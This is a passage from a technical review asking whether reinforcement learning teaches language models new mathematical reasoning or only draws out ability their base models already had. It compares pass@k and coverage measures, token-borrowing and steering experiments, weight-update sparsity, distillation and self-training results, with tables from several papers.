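| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. On OlympiadBench and Minerva, the new method's pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. The experiment shows that RL can improve single answers without reducing coverage, but it is much weaker evidence that RL extends coverage.

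Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sample every training problem up to 256 times to see how hard it is for the current model. They fine-tune the model on a few teacher-written solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then run GRPO on problems in a difficulty range suited to it. Across five models and three tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

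Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all its attempts at a test problem, the trained models solved 226. It follows from the paper's totals that they failed only 38 that the starting models had solved. Chance alone would have produced similar numbers of gains and losses, so the difference reflects a real change in the models.

But RL may not have caused this result. Each round added 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions, which can show a model approaches that it would never have sampled. The paper doesn't separate the effect of these solutions from that of the curriculum.

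The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the same model that Wen's group trusted to judge competition solutions, solved only 15.2 percent of MATH-500 on the first attempt and none of AIME 2024. Its answers may have hit a length limit or failed to parse. If so, part of the gain came from learning to finish or format an answer. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53.

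### Is one success in a thousand an ability?

Even a genuine solution may be useless if it appears only once in 1,000 attempts. If a program can check each attempt, as with code that has good tests, someone can run the model 1,000 times and keep the attempt that passes. But for an unsolved mathematics problem with no checker, nobody could tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones, and majority voting wouldn't find it either. Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can produce, not to measure its practical value.

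Researchers don't agree on how many attempts are enough for that purpose. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses at most 8, yet describes pass@k as a direct test of whether the model's output distribution contains any correct reasoning path. Eight attempts can't establish that, because a model with a 5 percent success rate would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

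*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting a minimum success rate instead. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). All thresholds count equally at k = 1, but nearly all the weight falls on thresholds close to zero when k is large.

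One of their tests used probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100 percent with 8,192 attempts. On a harder version, it beat the RL-trained models at large k, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 2.5 percent. The results below cover five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems.

| Model | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
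|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| After GRPO | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| After KL-Cov, an RL method that preserves variety | 33.6 | 23.3 |

These figures fit the definition of ability as reliable success on new cases, and by that standard RL added a good deal. The threshold must exceed the rate of lucky guesses, since someone guessing evenly among 30 answers would pass a 3 percent threshold on every problem. The choice of threshold can also affect which model scores higher. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at a threshold of 1 percent and neither at 10 percent, while the RL-trained model covers one problem at either threshold.

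### Reach under a stated budget

A pass@k score measures what a model can solve in k attempts with a given prompt, temperature, answer length and grader. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256, which shows both a gain in reliability and a loss in the range of problems the model can solve.

An advantage of large-k scores over single-attempt scores is that they can depend less on the model's habits. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 17.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and Yue and colleagues report 34.5 percent. Their pass@256 scores are much closer, at 94.1 and 96.2 percent.

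The curves are too coarse to show that RL adds nothing. They show that many current RL runs made models more reliable while reducing the range of problems they could solve in hundreds of attempts. But a base model's single success may be luck, and even a valid solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts isn't a reliable skill. Repeated failure doesn't prove that the skill is missing either, because a base model that doesn't write out its working may fail a problem hundreds of times and then solve it when its answer begins with "Okay".

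## What changes between a model and its RL-trained counterpart

Repeated sampling measures how often a base model and its RL-trained counterpart solve a problem, but not what they do differently. To look for the difference, researchers can compare the two models' weights, as well as their token choices and internal activity on the same text. The most informative studies then transfer one part of the difference to the base model and measure how much of the improvement it reproduces.

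### Borrowing tokens from the RL-trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, with no fine-tuning beforehand. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then let the base model write the answers again, with occasional help:

1. Both models read the text so far and rank the possible next tokens.
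2. If they have the same first choice, the software samples the next token from the base model as usual.
3. If their first choices differ, the software takes the RL-trained model's first choice.
4. The token joins the text that both models read, and the process repeats.

The software took only about 4 percent of the tokens from the RL-trained model. To compare this with other interventions, Zhang and colleagues calculated a recovery rate:

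> recovery = (score with the intervention − base score) ÷ (RL score − base score)

| How the answer was written | pass@1 | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7 | 51 |
| Base model, with the RL-trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4 | 90.5 |
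| RL-trained model | 19.3 | 100 |

The RL-trained model usually begins with "Alright", and so did every answer written with borrowed tokens. The borrowed tokens after that opening added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the particular tokens that the RL-trained model chose.

Power sampling, which favours texts with a high overall probability under the base model, did not help. It solved about 10.9 percent of the problems, while the base model solved 11.7 percent by always taking its most likely token. On these long problems, power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so power sampling may favour it.

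The 35 percent for "Alright" is far below what Wang and colleagues found with their opening cues, which did about as well as RL on MATH-500. Harder problems are one likely reason. A model that starts an easy problem well will often finish correctly, but a long AIME solution leaves many more chances for error after a good start. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-14B with its cue also did about as well as its RL-trained counterpart on AIME 2024. Qwen3-14B is more than three times as large as the model Zhang and colleagues used, and its counterpart was trained on easier problems. Zhang and colleagues tested the opening on only one model and only on AIME, so their experiment can't separate these possible causes.

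### Why a few tokens can be a large change

Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues from. In one successful answer, the text had reached a total of 404 + 405 = 809. The RL-trained model supplied "Wait", and the base model went on to check for double-counting. Borrowing also lengthened answers to an average of 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model and 6,504 for the RL-trained one.

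Four percent of 6,217 tokens is about 250 tokens. Even if each one settled a choice between only two options, together they could convey up to 250 bits of guidance, whereas choosing Olmo's opening cue from 20 candidates took fewer than five. The 90.5 percent recovery therefore shows where the two models' outputs differ, but it doesn't show that the base model could do as well without the RL-trained one. The 35 percent recovery from "Alright" is better evidence of what the base model could already do, because the model got no help after that word.

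Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the borrowed tokens in these answers were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2 percent were numbers. Words such as "Wait" and "Alright" were also rare. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain headings cut its score to 4.5 percent. Another rule forced the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL-trained model itself uses "Wait" almost six times per answer, so the benefit depends on where the word appears and what follows it.

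*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports similar experiments on a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two RL-trained counterparts, one trained with GRPO and the other with its variant DAPO. The team replaced the base model's tokens with the RL-trained model's wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. It also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the RL-trained model's answers. These are the results on AIME 2024.

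| Model writing most of the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GRPO-trained | 38 | 8.2 | above 25 |
| GRPO-trained | Base | 29 | 25.5 | below 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO-trained | 280 | 8.2 | above 44 |
| DAPO-trained | Base | 173 | 44.8 | below 8.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so the improvement doesn't depend on one word. The reverse test is weaker evidence, because disrupting a solution is easier than improving one. But the substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable to a reader, and a few dozen were enough to remove the whole gain from GRPO.

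Where the two models' probabilities differed substantially, the RL-trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time after DAPO and more than 90 percent after GRPO. The base model may still rarely make the whole series of choices, even though each one looks accessible. If it had an even chance of making each of 38 choices, it would make all of them about once in 275 billion attempts, though it wouldn't need to match every one to solve the problem.

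Borrowing tokens also preserved some of the variety that RL removes. Zhang and colleagues counted the different openings among 16 answers to the same problem, and found an average of 15.6 from the base model, 3.2 from the RL-trained model and 9.7 with borrowing. With 256 attempts per problem, borrowing solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems, the RL-trained model 61.4 percent and the base model 61.6 percent. The lead over the RL-trained model is probably real, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the lead over the base model could be chance. Drawing whole answers from one model or the other, in proportions that gave the same pass@1 as borrowing, solved 61.5 percent.

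RL's better choices can therefore be used without all of its loss of variety. This doesn't show that RL created solutions the base model lacked, because the two models reached 67.5 percent together. The comparison is also by number of attempts, and each attempt with borrowing takes more compute because both models run for every token.

### Looking inside the models

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text where it is strongest, which might be paragraph breaks or sentences that check a result. To test whether a direction affects what the model writes, they can add it to the activations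 while the model is running, which they call steering:

> new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α sets the strength. If steering makes a base model check its work competently, the machinery for checking was probably already there.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used both tools to build a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They sorted sentences from reasoning traces into kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, by training autoencoders with very small dictionaries on them. For each kind, they found a direction that made the base model write sentences of that kind. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. A classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to detect which kind of step should come next, and the software steers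 the base model towards it.

The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL, four by imitating a stronger model's traces, and one with both. The hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the RL-trained models but only 11 percent for those trained by imitation. The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already do, whereas imitation teaches it new ones.

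This substantially revises the 2025 version, which had five pairs, four of them with reasoning models trained by imitation. That version already concluded that RL teaches timing, and suggested that imitation might do the same. Its best-known figure, a 91 percent recovery on MATH-500, came from the fifth pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The new comparison is better suited to the question because it includes several models of each type. But two of the imitation-trained pairs in the 2025 version had recoveries of 57 and 60 percent on MATH-500, so the percentages evidently depend a good deal on the method and the test.

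The 2025 experiments also raise doubts about how much of the recovery comes from timing. For the pair with 91 percent recovery, Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the hybrid in turn.

| Version of the hybrid | MATH-500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4 |
| One general direction, with no kinds of step | 76.8 |
| General direction, plus kinds of step chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |
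| Reasoning model | 86.4 |

The general direction captured what reasoning traces have in common, including their style, but not when to use each kind of step. It still recovered 58 percent of the gap, much as a good opening does for some base models. Choosing the kinds of step properly added 6.6 points over choosing them at random. The software also tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from that model's influence on word choice, as in the token-borrowing experiments.

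*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) separately supports the idea that RL affects when a model uses an ability. It studies hybrid models, which can answer with or without a long trace, and reports that when RL improved such a model's performance in the non-thinking mode, much of the gain came from thinking behaviour that had spread from the thinking mode. Interventions on the weights and activations supported this explanation.

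### Right answers and correctly formatted answers

Two autoencoders trained separately will number their features differently, so their dictionaries can't show what changed during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one dictionary on activations from the starting model and all the saved versions from an RL run, so feature 4,974, for example, means the same thing throughout. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned rather than a base model.

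Over 600 steps of GRPO, only about ten features changed substantially, and the change was largest near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, the boundaries of formulas and breaks between steps. Those that weakened responded to things mentioned in the problem, units and connecting phrases.

Because the changes looked like formatting, Du and colleagues graded each answer twice. A strict grader required the right answer in the format that training rewarded, while a lenient one accepted the right answer in any format. The researchers also steered the starting model with the features that RL had strengthened.

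| Model | Right answer, any format (%) | Required format used (%) | Right answer in the required format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.5 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Before RL, with steering | 33.3 | 60.0 | 19.2 |
| After RL | 30.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

RL more than tripled the score on the strict measure but raised it by 3.3 points on the lenient one, well within the margin of error. In this short RL run, the model mostly learned how to present answers it could already work out, and steering reproduced that effect.

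Longer training had a larger effect. The short run appeared to plateau because its learning rate had shrunk towards zero. After 2,000 more steps from that point at a constant rate, the model answered correctly 40.8 percent of the time, counting answers in any format, compared with 30.0 percent for the starting model in that test. It also used the required format almost always. The gain of nearly 11 percentage points is modest compared with the change in formatting, but formatting can't easily explain it.

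Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model seems to need for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing formatting features had little effect. Forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained through RL. These features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the starting model.

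This makes the 11 percent recovery for imitation-trained models harder to interpret. If adding a fixed direction reproduces a skill, the base model probably had most of what the skill requires. If it doesn't, the base model may lack the skill, or the skill may depend on activity that changes from token to token, which a fixed direction can't supply. Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion about RL is therefore better supported than their conclusion that imitation installs new mechanisms.

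### How much of the network RL alters

RL also appears to leave many of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after various kinds of RL, including training on human preferences. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained with RL directly from the base model, the figure was 86 percent after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In two experiments, the researchers repeated the training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same model.

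Some weights appear unchanged because the models store them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away small changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. A weight of 0.5 can move by 0.001 and still look unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that this rounding makes the pattern more visible but doesn't cause it, because RL tends to make only tiny changes to certain weights. The proportion of unchanged weights falls as training continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026).

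The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since 14 percent of a very large network is still billions of weights. A better test is how small an update can be and still produce the improvement. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an add-on with less than half a percent as many weights as the base model was trained to copy the RL-trained model's choices. It matched the RL-trained model on GSM8K and MATH-500 for four pairs of base and RL-trained models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), RL with even smaller updates, under a kilobyte, often brought large models close to the results of full training. This worked less well with small models or with training other than RL.

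A kilobyte holds about as much text as a long paragraph, which is too little for a course in mathematics, so nearly all the knowledge these models used must already have been in the starting weights. This is some of the strongest evidence for elicitation, at least on the tasks tested. However, smaller updates don't always match full training. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 44.9 percent when RL could change every weight, 42.5 percent with a standard add-on and 40.5 percent with the smallest version of it.

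A small update can also greatly change what a system can do, just as correcting one character can make a broken program run. Whether the model already had an ability depends on how reliably it could use the knowledge in its weights before the update, and the size of the update doesn't measure that.

### What a recovery percentage means

A recovery rate depends on the scores of the baseline, the sampler and the RL-trained model. When Ji and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the original power sampler recovered 87 percent of RL's gain over ordinary sampling, but only 61 percent of its gain over low-temperature sampling. This difference helps explain why Zhang and colleagues, whose baseline used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, found that power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 percent of RL's gain on the same test with three other models.

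The recovery rate also becomes unstable when the gain from RL is small. In the steering experiment by Du and colleagues, it was about 114 percent on the strict measure and 175 percent on the lenient one. The 175 percent comes from dividing a gain of 5.8 points by one of 3.3, and both gains could be noise. Even the 90.5 percent reported by Zhang and colleagues has a 95 percent interval from 77 to 109 percent.

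Recovery rates also don't divide the gain from RL into shares with separate causes. Suppose a base model starts a solution well 30 percent of the time and correctly finishes 40 percent of its good starts, so it solves 12 percent of problems. RL raises these rates to 90 and 80 percent, so the trained model solves 72 percent.

| What is changed | Score (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better starts only | 36 | 40 |
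| Better finishes only | 24 | 20 |
| Both | 72 | 100 |

The two separate recoveries add up to only 60 percent because each improvement has a larger effect when the other is present. Better starts seem to account for 40 percent of the gain if they are added first and 80 percent if they are added second, with better finishes accounting for the rest. The 35 percent for "Alright" is likewise the effect of adding that opening to an otherwise unchanged base model. If either of two interventions would fix the same mistake on its own, both may show a high recovery, and the total can exceed 100 percent.

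These findings are also limited because the models were small, the training was short, and nearly all the tests were in mathematics. Du and colleagues' model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' main model had 4 billion and was trained with RL for 460 steps. The difference may grow when training improves the model more. In the Qwen Pilot Team's experiments, matching the GRPO-trained model took 38 borrowed tokens per answer, while matching the much stronger DAPO-trained model took 280. Frontier models have had far more RL than any of these, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on them without the weights from before and after RL.

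## Other training methods that yield the same ability

If a good opening or a few borrowed tokens can recover much of what RL adds, other kinds of training might produce the same ability. Developers have trained models to reason by using RL alone, imitating a stronger model, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, or including worked reasoning in mid-training. These methods are hard to separate because most recipes named after one also include some of another.

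### Reinforcement learning alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, the best-known example of training a model to reason with RL alone. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning on example answers. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. DeepSeek ran GRPO for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

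The traces also grew steadily longer, and ten words that DeepSeek associates with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", appeared five to seven times as often. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had developed reflection by itself. But longer answers contain more of most words, and "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length, so the higher limit may account for part of the late rise.

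Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, using R1-Zero's template. The base model already reflected in some of its answers, writing in one, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

They also found a duller reason for long traces. GRPO in its original form divides an attempt's influence by its length:

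> push on each token ∝ advantage ÷ number of tokens in the attempt

A wrong answer of 5,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 500 tokens, so training can make wrong answers longer. This makes growing length poor evidence of better reasoning, but it doesn't explain R1-Zero's gain in accuracy.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through many open models. In 18 RL runs from base models that hardly ever wrote it, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of them the word still appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens. When such base models were instead fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 began writing it. The researchers also taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 traces, then trained it with GRPO. After 400 steps the word had vanished, while accuracy had risen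 from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

RL can still increase reflection that is already there. The OLMo-3 base model often writes "wait", and RL more than doubled the rate. Human labels on 60 sentences suggest that real corrections also became more common, rising from 1.3 to 15.9 percent of sentences. Labels from one of the two language models that judged the same sentences showed a decrease, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such judges.

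### Imitating a stronger model

DeepSeek also compared RL with distillation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps and another to imitate about 800,000 answers from R1's training pipeline, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
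| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Both methods improved on the base model, which solves only about 8 percent of AIME 2024 in the Qwen Pilot Team's tests. Distillation worked better, but the comparison was uneven because the RL copy had to find its own solutions, while the distilled copy was given solutions from a model 20 times its size.

The stages of R1 itself give a fairer comparison, because they all go back to DeepSeek-V3-Base.

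| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of traces | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 answers | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

Dev3 was not itself trained with RL, but it matched R1-Zero in mathematics and beat it in programming. This shows that a model can learn to reason by imitation and end up about as good as one trained with RL. However, Dev3's reasoning examples were correct answers from a version that had been through RL, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek could have done without RL.

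Far smaller sets of examples can also have a large effect. Dev1's thousands of traces raised the base model from 15.6 to 59.0 percent on AIME. Two well-known sets, s1 and LIMO, are even smaller. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), which used them on instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, reports that s1 has 1,000 examples and LIMO has 817. The traces in s1 come from Google's Gemini, and a second version has traces from DeepSeek-R1. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a small number of examples can improve a base model more than RL does. As with the kilobyte-sized RL updates, most of the knowledge must already be in the starting model.

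*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model can learn to reason from QwQ-32B-Preview's correct solutions to 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 programming problems, and that training a small add-on to the model is enough. It argues that the structure of the reasoning traces matters more than their content.

*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) describes 1.89 million verified examples from three teacher models. Training on the answers of one teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, gave 84.3 percent on AIME 2024, more than DeepSeek reports for R1. The choice of teacher mattered even though every answer had passed a check. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), which used traces from two open models, similarly found that results depended on how well the traces suited the model being trained, as well as on how many there were.

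### Learning from one's own right answers

A model can also supply its own examples. *STaR* (2022) introduced this loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for many problems.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For the problems it got wrong, reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
4. Fine-tune on the results of both steps, then repeat.

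Without the third step, this is usually called rejection fine-tuning. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the training objective, which is ordinary imitation of the attempts that passed:

> loss = −average log-probability of (reasoning, answer), given the question

The simplest form of RL changes the model in the direction

> average of reward × gradient of log-probability of the attempt

If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, wrong attempts contribute nothing to the RL update, which then points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the right attempts. One small fine-tuning update on right attempts the model has just sampled is therefore also an RL update. In practice, GRPO also makes wrong attempts less likely, while STaR trains on a whole batch before sampling again. STaR also reveals answers to the model, so it can learn from problems it never solves unaided.

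The loop works only if the model already has some ability, and GPT-2 had too little even for arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause the opposite problem, because guesses are often correct and the bad reasoning behind them is accepted too.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested a single round on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using up to eight correct answers for each of 7,500 training problems.

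| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its own right answers | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| RL | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the RL-trained model's right answers | 80.5 | 74.2 |

Training on the model's own answers hardly helped on new problems, while training on the RL-trained model's answers brought nearly the whole gain. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL produced better responses that were absent from the base model's distribution. "Absent" may be too strong, because RL could have made one good way of answering much more common, which imitation then copied. That would fit the Olmo result, where the opening tokens accounted for all of RL's gain on MATH-500. One round of training on the model's own answers is also a weak version of STaR, which samples again from the improved model. With Qwen2.5-3B, one round raised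 accuracy from 54.9 to 58.7 percent, while RL reached 63.6.

### Mid-training on reasoning

OLMo-3 shows the effect of mid-training most clearly because its developers released checkpoints from each stage. In tests by Kou and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.1 percent on MATH-500 after ordinary pre-training, 35.7 percent after mid-training, and 51.2 percent as a finished base model. During mid-training, which used data that included well over 100,000 reasoning traces, the frequency of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. The gain in accuracy is probably inflated, since a model that never states an answer clearly also scores zero. The data also changed in other ways at the same time, so these results can't be attributed entirely to the traces.

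Newer base models already score so high on MATH-500 that later training adds little. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 89.6 percent and the finished version 88.2 percent. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 88.1 percent in its base version and 92.1 percent in its finished version. MATH-500 is an old, public test, and harder problems might well show a larger difference.

### Habits that RL can build on

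How much a model improves with RL also depends on what it learned beforehand. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B identical RL on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30 percent.

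Before RL, Qwen checked its results, backed out of failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits, then ran the RL again. This time Llama did about as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples had no reasoning, or had filler of the same length in its place, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30 to 35 percent.

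Models can also learn these habits from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that displayed the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text, Llama again matched Qwen under RL. Training on a control set of the same size and format, made from pages with few such habits, brought little improvement.

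The controls make this good evidence that RL depends on what the starting model tends to do. It is less clear that these habits matter on other tasks, since Countdown rewards trial and error. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, RL raised accuracy on competition problems while the models used fewer reflective phrases. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which covers RL on many base models, reports that training fails when the difficulty of the problems doesn't match what the model can already explore.

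### Accuracy, coverage and variety

RL and imitation can produce models that are similarly accurate but differ in other ways. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 answers per problem and grouped those with similar text. The table gives the average number of groups for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024 and 7-billion-parameter models on the programming test HumanEval.

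| Model | AIME, right | AIME, wrong | HumanEval, right | HumanEval, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Distillation | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| Distillation, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

RL removed many wrong paths and some right ones, while distillation added right ones. The researchers think this explains why it works well to distil first and then run RL. They conclude that imitation leaves wrong paths in place, which holds for AIME but not for programming, where distillation removed most of them. The measure also compares strings of characters, so two wordings of one method can count as two paths. A model with more right answers also has more answers to group, which inflates the figure for distillation. This effect can't explain why right paths were lost under RL, because accuracy was rising at the time.

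Kim and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues before them, found that distillation widens coverage, and they asked why. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 70.0 percent of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7 percent for its base model. Kim and colleagues then distilled a model using answers from QwQ-32B only for problems that the base model had solved at least once. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 percent, but the base model caught up when given many attempts, as it does with RL. They conclude that imitation widens coverage only when it brings new knowledge.

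This is plausible, but their model learned from at most 30,000 answers and DeepSeek's from 800,000, so the amount of training could also explain the difference. They add that both RL and their own distillation made the model worse at the hardest problems. The base model had solved 18 problems only one to four times in 256 attempts, and their distilled model never solved seven of them. Some of that is probably chance, because the base model might also have missed a few of the 18 in a second run.

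### Does imitation only hide the RL?

R1's traces came from RL, as did those of most other popular teachers, so a critic can say that distillation is an indirect form of RL. Historically, this is right. The teacher searched through millions of attempts, and the student learned from the results without repeating the search. The success of s1 or R1's distilled models is no evidence that anyone could have produced those traces without RL.

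But the objection doesn't show that reasoning and RL are the same thing, because the student can solve new problems without ever having received a reward. Some teachers also predate the reasoning models. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that TinyGSM used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 12.3 million mathematics problems, and that a model with only 125 million parameters scored 63.1 percent after training on them. OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 to human preferences, but released it well over a year before o1. These were school problems, and no equally clear example stands out for competition mathematics.

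An ability credited to RL may also come partly from imitation. DeepSeek states that it did not deliberately include synthetic data in the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It adds that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero was trained from this base model, so it was not a pure case of RL either.

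DeepSeek tried to rule out the influence of traces from reasoning models by using Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 RL updates, it solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version solved 7.9 percent. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. RL can evidently improve a model substantially without such traces, but DeepSeek got a much better result by distilling R1 into a model of the same size, which solved 55.5 percent of AIME 2024.

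### What developers disclose

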